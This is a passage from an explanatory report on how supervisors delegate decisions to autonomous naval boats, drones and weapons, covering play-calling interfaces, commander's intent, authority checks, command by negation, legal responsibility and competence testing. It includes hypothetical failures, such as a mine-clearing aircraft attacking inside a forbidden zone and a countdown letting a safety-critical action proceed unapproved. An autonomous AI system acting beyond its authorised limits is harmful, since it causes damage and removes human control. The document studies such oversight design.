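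The prototypes Miller described in 2005 handled plans and stipulations, but not yet goals or negative constraints, and the operator of the combat-aircraft version could not define a new play. A separate system used policies to allocate battlefield radio capacity according to a commander's priorities. Later work extended play-calling to mixed fleets. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, in which one operator controls air, ground and sea-surface vehicles. When the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, a software agent recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors.

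### Play-calling in experiments

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, manual waypoints, or both. When participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, Playbook helped them win more often and finish sooner. They performed best when they could mix plays with manual control, but rated their workload slightly higher.

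In a comparison of eight interfaces, participants did better with the flexible ones when they supervised four robots, but not when they supervised eight robots. A likely explanation is that choosing how to control each robot uses up some of the attention that delegation is meant to save. Someone supervising twelve boats may therefore not benefit from flexibility either.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) call the evidence for delegation by operators preliminary and ask whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. They also describe an alternative, in which software takes over a task when the operator is struggling. Participants in their simulation supervised one air vehicle and one ground vehicle, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software took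 over target identification only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. Those participants then noticed more changes than participants who got the same help regardless of performance. Both kinds of help reduced reported workload compared with manual control. However, the supervisor no longer chooses when to delegate, which can make the system harder to predict.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment in which six pairs of men each shared three or five simulated drones while watching two neighbouring areas. The men were aged 19 to 25, played video games for at least ten hours a week, and had no military or piloting experience. They had to attack high-value targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages. They worked manually, with tools for managing the cameras, or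 with three plays: watch a place, patrol a route, and prepare an attack.

| Measure | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in attacking high-value targets | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the urban area | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

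Attacks in the urban area took roughly half as long with plays as under manual control, and plays also helped operators mark civilian vehicles. Plays made no significant difference to tracking or reported workload, and participants answered fewer chat messages with them than under manual control. Fern and colleagues conclude that Playbook performed better overall, but its lead over manual control in the overall score was not statistically significant. They point out that the score did not include speed, where the plays did well. The experimenters had built the plays around the tasks in the test. A supervisor at sea will sometimes face a problem that no play fits, and these results give little idea of how much a playbook helps then.

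Supervisors who delegate must also remember which decisions they have handed over. *Best of Both Worlds* (2013) reports that operators using AIMS, another delegation interface, accurately remembered who was responsible for what, and that their trust in the automation roughly matched what it could do.

### Joining intent, rules and authority

The paired operators in the drone experiment could also pass drones to each other. An operator who wanted a drone clicked "request", the operator who held it approved, and control passed at once without a superior taking part. This was easy because both operators had the same mission and the same rules. An operator who takes over another ship's aircraft may have a different mission and different rules.

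McDermott and Folds propose a language for that situation called RECITAL, short for "Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language". Rules of engagement set out what forces may do and under what conditions. Armed forces normally keep them in separate documents from the order stating the commander's intent, and may transfer authority in another message. RECITAL would combine all three in a form that both people and machines can use.

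McDermott and Folds write that keeping these flows of information separate is a common cause of failures in control, though they give no data on how common. For example, someone who receives an order may act on it without knowing that a rule elsewhere forbids part of it, and someone who takes over a vehicle may get the controls without learning what the previous operator was trying to do.

Their main example is a fictional mission to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command orders the USS Coronado to clear a suspected minefield within 24 hours. The rules of engagement forbid reconnaissance drones from flying below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. The Coronado's drone can detect mines only from 2,000 feet or lower, and one corner of the area lies about nine and a half miles from the Iranian island of Qeshm. An operator who had read only the order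 would send the drone into that corner and break the rules.

The Coronado's drone then develops a fault. The ship's planners discover that another ship, the USS San Diego, controls an experimental aircraft called the RQ-X, which is waiting at an island base for a landing slot. It can detect mines down to 25 metres and destroy them down to 10 metres. The mission then runs as follows:

1. At midnight, the San Diego transfers control of the RQ-X to the Coronado.
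2. The RQ-X flies for an hour to the minefield and spends up to two hours finding mines and destroying the shallow ones.
3. The Coronado returns control to the San Diego by 03:40.
4. The San Diego recovers the aircraft by 04:15, when it reaches the limit of its endurance.

McDermott and Folds want the operators to be able to decide on this transfer themselves. The Coronado's operators are less familiar with this type of aircraft, so the interface would describe the mission at six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to full technical logs. It would also show the intent and the rules, with notes from each level of command above them. The operators would then have the information to decide, but they would still need permission, so the superiors of both ships would have to agree in advance that operators may lend each other aircraft.

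Another episode shows when the decision should go back to a person. The RQ-X finds what may be a mine close to a zone it must not enter. Neither its maps nor the operator's are precise enough to show whether the object is inside the zone, so the aircraft destroys it. More accurate satellite data would have shown that the mine was inside the zone, and the attack causes an international incident. With RECITAL, an alert would prompt the operator to look for better data, and the RQ-X would hand back control for that part of the mission. This failure came from missing information, so putting the intent and the rules in the same message would not have been enough to prevent it.

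McDermott and Folds built a simple demonstration with narrated maps at different levels of detail and an interface modelled on Facebook. The software to find relevant information and deliver it to each operator existed only as a box in their model. They describe the work as highly conceptual and report no trial with operators, so the transfer between ships remains a design aim.

### Different authority at different steps

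The RQ-X might search for mines on its own but need a person's approval to destroy one. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines this kind of split in authority for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. It divides a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

They began with two uniform patterns, each keeping the same level of automation through all four steps. In task delegation, the software proposes and ranks tasks and the person selects one. In goal delegation, the person sets goals. The software then generates tasks, starts the best one and informs the person, who can intervene only after the task has begun. Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. The experts had no clear overall preference and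 saw strengths in both, depending on the situation.

The researchers therefore designed a mixed pattern. The software gathers and interprets information largely on its own, but the person can inspect the unfiltered data. The software then ranks possible actions and explains its reasons, and the person can overrule the ranking or add another action. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping boats out of each other's way, but needs approval for actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict. Two more experts judged this version and also preferred different levels of automation for different steps, depending on the context.

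Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude that the mixed pattern best reflects operational, regulatory and technological realities, but they say they have not fully evaluated their claims for it. Four experts can judge whether a design seems sensible, but showing that it works better would require a trial that measured speed and errors, especially as the researchers warn that people may become confused about who is in control.

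The detailed version of the approval rule also has a gap, because it lets a safety-critical action go ahead either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. A supervisor busy with eleven other boats could miss the countdown, and the action would go ahead without approval. Planners can, however, require human approval for critical tasks throughout the mission. If an action can't be undone, the boat should hold off when the countdown runs out.

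### Machines that read intent

All these methods require someone to put an order into a form a machine can use, which is hardest for intent. Holder reports an analysis of 97 military intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from official guidance on content and structure. One response is to give intent a standard structure. McDermott and Folds build on a proposal by Gustavsson and colleagues that divides intent into the purpose, the key actions, the desired end state, and "expressives", which convey anything else the commander means.

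In 2022, McDermott and Folds considered it impractical to convey intent to automated systems in ordinary text, because that would need language processing far beyond what was available. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. A current model can read a supervisor's written order, sort it into purpose, actions, limits and end state, and fill in the parameters of a play. A conventional planner can then check whether the boats can carry it out. The supervisor does not have to learn a special language, but if the model misreads the order, the planner may receive a valid plan that the supervisor did not intend.

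Holder lists seven types of robot behaviour that can count as "following intent", roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is carrying out a basic command, such as moving an object from one point to another. The next is interpreting an ambiguous reference, such as "behind the parked car", where the robot has to work out which car and from whose point of view. To meet a condition such as "go there undetected", it has to judge who might see it and from where. It is harder still to work out the tasks from a broad assignment, such as checking a route before the unit departs. The robot may also have to recognise that the situation has changed and interrupt its task for something more important that nobody assigned, such as recovering a casualty.

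Language models help most with the parts of this list that depend on the wording of an order. A model given the order "check behind the rock" still needs the boat's sensors to identify the rock, and has to work out whether "behind" means as seen from the boat or from the shore. Breaking off a task is difficult because the boat has to detect the change and then estimate whether the supervisor would consider it important enough.

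That judgement often depends on shared rules and priorities that the order leaves out, which Miller calls the "backplane". A football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, because everybody already knows. In 2014, Miller saw giving machines this common sense as a long-standing challenge that built-in defaults partly met. For example, a drone might return to a set point when it loses its control signal. Language models have learned much of this background from text, and a model would probably tell a boat to stop for the capsized kayak. But that text doesn't cover what a particular supervisor cares about on a particular day, such as a promise to keep the harbour entrance clear for a ferry at six o'clock.

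People with the same military training also misread intent. In a field experiment by Shattuck that Holder describes, battalion commanders wrote orders and company commanders used them to write their own. The company commanders then received reports of unexpected events, such as an obstacle that made their assigned mission impossible, and said how they would respond. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of those 17 turned out to be poor matches when examined more closely. How long a pair had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about the meaning of basic terms such as "delay".

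Better language processing alone will not remove such disagreements, because the order may not settle the question. "Do not lose a boat to save an hour" is easy to read, but it doesn't specify whether a boat that runs out of fuel and drifts until morning counts as lost. The supervisor may not have considered that case. If the boat explains its plan before it acts, the supervisor can decide, but the explanation takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

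## Limits on delegated authority and responsibility for its use

An autonomous boat that might misinterpret its supervisor's intent needs limits that apply however it interprets an order. People often sense from experience, or from knowing their boss, when a decision exceeds their authority, but a machine needs an explicit check for this just before it acts on a decision.

### How a node checks its own authority

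Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, places that check inside 4D/RCS, a control architecture for uncrewed vehicles. Its designers intended it for military hierarchies that run from high command down to the motors of a single vehicle. It consists of nodes, each of which may be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. A node takes its tasks from exactly one node above it and sets tasks for the nodes below. Nodes at the same level share a store of knowledge, and every node has four working parts:

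1. **Sensory processing** interprets what the sensors and lower nodes report, and passes it upwards.
2. **The world model** keeps a picture of the situation, in as much detail as that level needs, and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
3. **Value judgement** scores those predictions against the success criteria that came with the task, and ranks the options.
4. **Behaviour generation** turns the chosen option into action, or into tasks for the nodes below.

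Behaviour generation checks the option that value judgement ranks first against the node's authorised power before the option takes effect. Gillespie defines authorised power as the range of actions a node may take without referring to a superior, "no other actions being allowed". Because this is a list of permitted actions, a boat may not tow a drifting dinghy if nobody considered whether it should be allowed to. A list of prohibitions would permit the attempt after the same oversight.

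Gillespie would allow machine learning in every part of the node except behaviour generation. A learned model can then propose a strange course, but before the boat can take it, behaviour generation applies a fixed check that engineers can test. The check still relies on the world model's predictions, so if the world model wrongly predicts that a course will stay clear of the ferry lane, behaviour generation will let the boat take it.

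Limits are easiest to write for low-level nodes, where they can be distances, speeds and forces. For higher-level nodes, a limit has to reflect what a court would consider reasonable, which Gillespie describes as a societal and legal term rather than an engineering one. Lawyers, social scientists and engineers would have to work together to translate that term into fixed bounds.

### One decision inside the limit and one outside

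Suppose the supervisor lets a boat go up to 500 metres outside its strip and use up to 5% of its fuel to check an echo, but forbids it to enter the ferry lane. To meet its success criteria, the boat must identify any raft-sized echo within ten minutes.

The boat picks up an echo 400 metres outside its strip. The world model predicts the boat can get there in about 80 seconds using 1% of its fuel. Value judgement ranks going there now above finishing the current track first. Behaviour generation finds the distance, fuel and route all within the limits, so the boat turns towards the echo without asking the supervisor.

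An hour later, it picks up another echo, 900 metres away on the far side of the ferry lane. The direct course would take three minutes but cross the lane. Going round the end of the lane would take a quarter of an hour and lead the boat too far from its strip. The boat may watch the echo through its camera from where it is, but cannot identify it at that range. None of the options is both permitted and good enough, so the boat makes a referral:

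1. It carries out its fail-safe plan, which is to hold short of the lane and keep the camera on the echo.
2. It sends the supervisor the echo's position, the options it considered and the reason each one failed.
3. The supervisor looks for options that the boat does not have, such as sending another boat from the far side or temporarily letting this one cross.
4. If the supervisor has no acceptable option either, the decision goes up to the rescue coordinator.
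5. The answer comes back as a new task, with new limits if necessary, and the boat runs the same check on it.

The boat's referral to its supervisor depended as much on the ten-minute criterion as on the ban on the ferry lane. In Gillespie's procedure, a node whose best option is forbidden tries the next one, and refers the decision only when no option is left. Without the criterion, the boat would have chosen a permitted action, such as continuing along its strip, and the supervisor would never have heard about the echo. A supervisor therefore has to define which results are inadequate as well as which actions are allowed.

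Gillespie also suggests triggers that make a node consult the team's human leader before certain critical actions, even when it could otherwise go ahead. Each trigger adds to the supervisor's queue, and Gillespie warns that people will stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms.

### Command by permission and by negation

Under command by permission, a subordinate proposes an action and waits for approval. Under command by negation, the subordinate announces the action and proceeds unless the superior vetoes it, so the superior's silence allows the action instead of blocking it. The US Navy has long used command by negation in its carrier groups, where separate commanders for air, surface and submarine threats act on their own initiative and the officer in overall command intervenes only to overrule them.

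| Superior's state | Permission | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | The boat acts once it has approval | The boat acts unless it receives a veto |
| Overloaded | The boat waits, and work stops | The boat acts, often before anyone has read its notice |
| Out of contact | The boat does not act | The boat acts, and nobody can veto it |

Overload can make a veto almost worthless. Suppose each boat announces its decisions 30 seconds before acting, and the radio link takes 10 of those seconds, leaving the supervisor 20. In the queueing model used earlier, the supervisor deals with a notice within time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t). If all three decisions a minute arrive as notices, and each takes as long to handle as a request would, the supervisor has a 28% chance of reaching any one of them in time. With fifteen boats, the chance falls to 8%. If the boats announce only one decision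 a minute and make the rest without notice, it rises to 63%, so announcing fewer decisions gives the supervisor more real control over those that are announced.

Gillespie's design includes an interface that monitors the leader for signs of overload, such as slow responses, and suggests ways to reduce the workload. It cannot reassign the leader's tasks by itself, so an overloaded leader has to deal with another message before getting any relief. Gillespie also suggests a temporary surrogate chain of command, in which somebody else takes over part of the leader's role while the leader concentrates on the most important tasks.

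If the communication link fails completely, a boat that needs permission to check an echo will leave it unchecked unless the supervisor has set a lost-link default in advance. A boat that may act unless the supervisor objects will keep searching, but it then has full authority without anyone having chosen to give it. The supervisor could prevent this by letting a boat act only after it receives an acknowledgement of its notice. An automatic acknowledgement would show only that the message had reached the console, not that the supervisor had read it.

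Negation suits an action only if the supervisor can receive and read the notice, decide, and get a veto back before the action becomes irreversible. A boat heading for an echo can turn round at any moment, and an unwanted trip wastes only some fuel and time. But the boat cannot take back its one spare life raft once the clamp opens. The supervisor can therefore manage the approach by negation but require the boat to get permission before it drops the raft.

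Waiting for permission before an irreversible action can also do permanent harm. A swimmer in cold water may not survive until the supervisor answers. For such cases, the supervisor can authorise the drop in advance under narrow conditions, for example when the camera shows a person in the water and no other boat can arrive within five minutes. The boat then needs no further approval, and the supervisor has made the decision before knowing who would be in the water.

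### Why responsibility stays behind

A superior can grant authority and take it back, but responsibility comes from outside the team. A court, an employer or an injured person holds somebody to account, and a supervisor cannot change that by delegating a decision to an autonomous boat.

The law can, however, move responsibility from one person or organisation to another. Gillespie cites the English and Scottish Law Commissions, which concluded in 2022 that the organisations supplying and maintaining an automated driving system should be responsible for it when the vehicle is autonomous, and that the driver should be responsible in all other cases. The commissions considered levels of autonomy legally meaningless for this purpose, because a court needs to know which of the two sets of rules applies.

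Research on highly automated cars offers a condition for judging whether such an arrangement is fair:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The symbols compare sets of decisions more than quantities. People should be responsible only for decisions they have the authority to make, and should have authority only over decisions they have the skill, time and tools to make. Control, meaning the actual steering of events, should lie with a party that has both the ability and the authority. The party with more control should carry more responsibility. A supervisor who is responsible for a collision and may override the boat, but reads its notice 40 seconds after the impact, has responsibility and authority without the ability to prevent the collision.

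Designers sometimes knowingly give a person authority that exceeds their ability. One European prototype car could brake in an emergency that left the driver no time to react, but the driver could still override it because the law required that drivers always be able to overrule the automation.

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, argues that aviation routinely has the same mismatch. Aerospace America (2026) reports that she told an industry forum that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under Part 91.3 of the US aviation rules, this applies even to a remote pilot, however much the automation does. The pilot has to watch an increasingly complex system, notice subtle faults and take over at once, often in situations they rarely practise. Pritchett cites a 1951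 National Research Council report as early evidence that people are poor monitors.

Part 91.3 is consistent on paper, because it makes the pilot in command both responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Pritchett's strongest argument is that pilots, although free to overrule the automation, often cannot tell in time that they should.

Pritchett does not dispute that pilots are capable. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and the crew usually deals with them quietly. But those pilots are aboard and involved in the flight, so their record cannot show how well a remote supervisor would cope. Pritchett wants automation that reports what it is doing, detects when it is near its limits and requests help. That amounts to a duty of referral, which would restore the pilot's ability only if the request came early enough to act on.

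### Answering for decisions too fast to supervise

Gillespie reduces the legal position to one design requirement, that an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

If a boat cuts through a fishing net while turning towards an echo, its log should show the option it chose, the limit that allowed that option and who set the limit. If the supervisor had widened the limit that morning, investigators turn to the supervisor. If the boat was following a factory setting, they turn to whoever approved it at the manufacturer. If the boat went outside its limits, they turn to the organisation that designed or maintained the check on those limits. Gillespie accepts that this puts a heavy burden on the person who specifies what a node must refer upwards.

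Even when an enquiry identifies the person responsible for a decision, it may be unfair to blame them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over their behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it. Faster decisions make this worse by leaving supervisors less time to intervene. A supervisor who has 20 seconds to read a notice, with others waiting, has little control over the result, and one who only receives a record of a decision made in milliseconds has no control over it.

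One reply is that people are responsible for the choices they had time to make, including the limits they set and the conditions in which they released the boat. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) propose remedies that fit this reply, including design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life. The reply works well for the fishing net accident, which anyone who sends fast boats into fishing waters can foresee. It works less well when a learned component stays within its limits but causes a kind of harm that no trial revealed.

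The law can also make the operator or manufacturer pay for damage without proof that anyone was careless, as it often does for defective products. Payment would probably satisfy the owner of the net, but the family of someone mistakenly killed by a weapon may still want to know who did wrong.

The remaining option is to keep such decisions with people and accept the delay. The delay is not worth it for steering around logs, where tight technical limits make most harm foreseeable. It is much easier to justify for the use of force, where an action within the limits can still kill someone nobody meant to harm.

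### What the rules reserve for people

The main US policy on this is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so details of the 2023 text may have changed since. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this.

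The 2023 text requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Its three classes of weapon correspond roughly to the forms of command above, although the directive does not use those terms.

| Class | Who selects the target | Nearest form of command |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Permission |
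| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Negation |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, without further intervention | Full authority within set limits |

The semi-autonomous class includes even homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that operators use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The definition of the operator-supervised class requires that people be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is the same condition that makes a veto useful on a boat.

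Approval of the weapon itself is the decision most firmly reserved for senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that target only objects, not people, if they defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, or defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

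Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither this version nor its predecessor makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is, or who decides. The vagueness lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a slow search for a single vehicle. It also means two commanders could delegate very different decisions and both claim to comply.

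In its draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, a US Senate committee tried to fill part of the gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would make Gillespie's kind of enquiry possible. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. But it also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

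*Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the policy Britain's Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. Britain therefore agrees with the US on the central point that a person must shape the use of force but need not approve every shot.

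The June 2026 memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as placing accountability in the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower and concerns free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. If an enquiry traced a weapon's fault to its supplier's design, the supplier might be held responsible even though it could not have disabled the weapon.

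### What current military systems may decide

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs. The 2023 text sets rules for whole classes of weapon and does not list what individual systems may decide. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that people routinely conflate these classes and that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

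Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype built to fly alongside crewed US fighters, made its first flight on 31 October 2025. Anduril said the aircraft followed a mission plan, managed its own flight controls and throttle, and returned to land at the push of a button, with an operator "on the loop". This account of how the aircraft flies does not show whether it may choose a target.

Boeing reports that in a December 2025 test in Australia, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied tracking data. According to Boeing, the MQ-28 adjusted its own position and closed on the target, then received authorisation to engage from an E-7A, a crewed early-warning aircraft. People delegated the manoeuvring, which they could still call off, and kept the decision to fire.

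Both accounts describe flights on which the maker had strong reasons to show restraint as well as skill. In a war, rules of engagement would set the limits for each mission, and armed forces rarely publish these rules in full.

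## Training and proof of competence

The MQ-28's shot over Australia showed that the aircraft could manoeuvre into position once, against one target. To delegate that manoeuvre routinely, a superior would need to know how often the aircraft succeeds and in which conditions. Human subordinates also have to prove their competence. They need practice at using the freedom they are given, and their supervisors need practice at not intervening.

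### People who receive decisions

Suppose a crewed lifeboat joins the twelve boats, and the supervisor lets its coxswain decide when to leave the assigned track to inspect floating debris. This decision requires judging whether the debris came from the raft and how far it has drifted, so skill in handling the lifeboat does not qualify the coxswain to make it. A trainer can test that judgement with twenty past sightings whose outcomes are known.

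The coxswain also has to know enough of the wider plan to judge how a detour would affect the search. Ten minutes spent on doubtful debris may leave a gap in the search if no other boat can cover the lifeboat's strip before dark, but matters little if a helicopter will sweep the strip within the hour.

People who have always asked for approval tend to keep asking, so crews need practice in acting without it. In an exercise, the trainer can cut the radio, or have the supervisor refuse to answer any question that the coxswain has authority to settle. The debrief should judge each choice on what the coxswain knew at the time, because crews who see a colleague blamed for a reasonable choice that turned out badly will start referring every decision to the supervisor. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study of Australian officers' attitudes to autonomous systems,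 describes military culture as something that doctrine codifies and exercises reinforce. If an army praises initiative in its doctrine but rewards officers for asking first in exercises, they will probably learn to ask first.

### Supervisors who hand decisions over

The mismatches in Shattuck's field experiment showed that writing usable intent is harder than it looks. The experiment's procedure would make a good drill. The supervisor writes an intent, the trainer invents an unexpected event, and the supervisor then sees how the subordinate interpreted the order. The drill is easy to repeat with machines, because the boats' planner can run one order against hundreds of simulated incidents before the search begins.

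A supervisor must also resist reversing a decision merely because they would have chosen differently. Each reversal takes the supervisor's attention, and a human subordinate who is overruled several times will begin to ask before deciding. A trainer can replay the reversed decisions in a simulator to see how the subordinate's original choices would have turned out. If only 3 of 20 reversals improved the result, the supervisor is meddling, but if 17 did, the subordinate has too much authority.

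Stepping in at the right moment depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen et al., 2024) proposes a three-phase course for soldiers operating a Norwegian drone swarm called Valkyrie. The soldiers first learn which tasks the drones can do alone in simple and complex surroundings. They then watch how the drones' need for help varies with conditions. Finally, they plan and fly simulated missions in which they choose how closely to work with the drones.

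In the proposal's example, the drones can do three tasks alone when little is happening, but only one when the surroundings are complex and changing fast. The soldiers also practise returning tasks to the drones once things calm down, which a course built only around emergencies would leave out. The researchers have not yet tested the course.

### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, which lets them predict what it will do. Team members share a mental model when their understandings of the task and of each other's roles agree closely enough for each to anticipate what the others need. A supervisor who knows that the boats always check the nearest echo first does not need to call and ask why one passed a distant cluster.

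The standard evidence that similar mental models help teams comes from human teams. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, cites an experiment by Mathieu and colleagues in which 56 pairs of students flew missions in a flight-combat simulator. Pairs with more similar mental models worked together better and performed better. The experimenters measured similarity but did not control it, so other differences between the pairs may explain part of the result.

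Agreement is harder to reach with a machine than with another person. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews working at a distance, reports that human-autonomy teams score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of a situation. The review attributes this to software agents that fail to anticipate and coordinate, especially during unexpected events. Training people cannot make the software anticipate better, but it can teach them when not to rely on it to do so.

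*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching people about a software teammate. Sixty participants, most of them experienced gamers, each flew a simulated aircraft beside a second one flown by software that followed fixed rules. The pair earned points for identifying targets and the targets' weapons, but identifying weapons meant flying close enough to risk damage. The software's aircraft withstood damage better, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. One group read a six-page description of the software, another flew a practice round beside it, and a control group learned only how to command it. Everyone then flew four rounds of four minutes.

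Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the control group. Participants who had read about the agent were quickest, but they became cautious, which kept their scores down. Those who had practised with it took more risks and experimented more, but reported a weaker understanding of how it worked. In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the agent chose its path and targets, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description, structured practice and free exploration, which the experiment did not test.

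Training can also target how the team communicates. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 30 teams operating a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Each team had two participants and a researcher's accomplice who played the autonomous agent. Some teams received coordination training, in which one member set a pattern of passing on information before anyone asked. Others learned about the agent's shortcomings, and the rest received control training. The researchers then made the automation and the agent fail during missions.

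Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Teams that had learned about the agent's shortcomings trusted it more steadily but performed no better than the control teams. In a related analysis, Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that the coordination-trained teams volunteered information more often, though the difference appeared to shrink over time, which suggests that teams need refresher training. Because a person played the agent, the experiment does not show how well people learn the odder failures of real software.

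Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *There's no "I" in HAT* that a mental model can also go out of date when a software update changes how a machine behaves without its teammates knowing what changed or why. If an update makes the boats check the largest echo first, a supervisor who used to predict their choice correctly will now get it wrong. Each update that alters a delegated decision therefore calls for new training as well as new tests.

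### Testing a machine one decision at a time

Testers have to judge a boat's competence separately for each type of decision and set of conditions. A boat that reliably avoids logs in daylight may be unable to avoid them at night, or to recognise a swimmer even in daylight. A boat's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it has passed testing, such as waves below two metres, visibility above one kilometre and a working radar.

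Two proposals for grading software agents could contribute to such a test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which its success rate passes a set threshold. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes testing an agent with a user on standby, recording every request for help, and finding the least user involvement with which the agent passes. For the boats, testers could find the least help needed for each decision in each set of conditions, since fog can make a boat fail at an easy task and a scale of complexity alone would miss this.

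The number of trials needed depends on how rare errors must be. If a boat makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it hits fewer than one log in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a collision. Testing each combination of day or night, calm or rough water, and clear air or fog separately would take eight times as many, or 24,000. Simulation can supply most of these if trials at sea confirm that it is realistic. Fewer than 40 faultless trials would show an error rate below 8%, so decisions whose errors do little harm can be delegated much sooner than those whose errors do serious harm.

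Supervisors also have to remember the envelope. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that people form more accurate mental models of an AI when they can see where it makes errors, and that the simplicity and consistency of those boundaries matter. A rule such as "not in fog" is easier to use than a formula combining visibility, wave height and the angle of the sun, even if the formula is more precise.

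When conditions fall outside the envelope, the boat should lose its authority for the affected decisions and keep the rest. In fog it might slow down, refer any doubtful obstacle, and continue to manage its own fuel. The Valkyrie drones already monitor themselves for a lost link, a low battery or a position outside their assigned area, and their response can vary by mission. The boat also needs a margin, because it will have no time to stop if it notices the limit only after visibility has gone.

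### How a machine estimates its own competence

A machine can look for limits that are harder to detect than fog by estimating, before it acts, how well it is likely to do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) sets out a method called factorized machine self-confidence, which combines five indicators: the likely outcome, the quality of the planning software, the quality of its model of the world, the match with the user's intent, and past experience.

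To assess the likely outcome, the planner estimates how often its plan would meet a standard set by an evaluator. Suppose a boat simulates 1,000 trips to an echo and gets home with enough fuel in 940 of them. If the required success rate is 95%, the boat refers the decision. If the model of the sea leaves out a strong current, all 1,000 trips share the same mistake, so the method scores the model separately. It is safer to let a low self-estimate narrow the tested envelope than to let a high one widen it.

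### Learning from a supervisor when to act alone

Tests before deployment can't cover every harbour or every kind of weather. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a machine that starts within tested limits and learns from its supervisor's reactions which situations it can handle without help. In each situation it chooses both an action and one of four levels of autonomy. The costs below come from a later simulation of a self-driving car.

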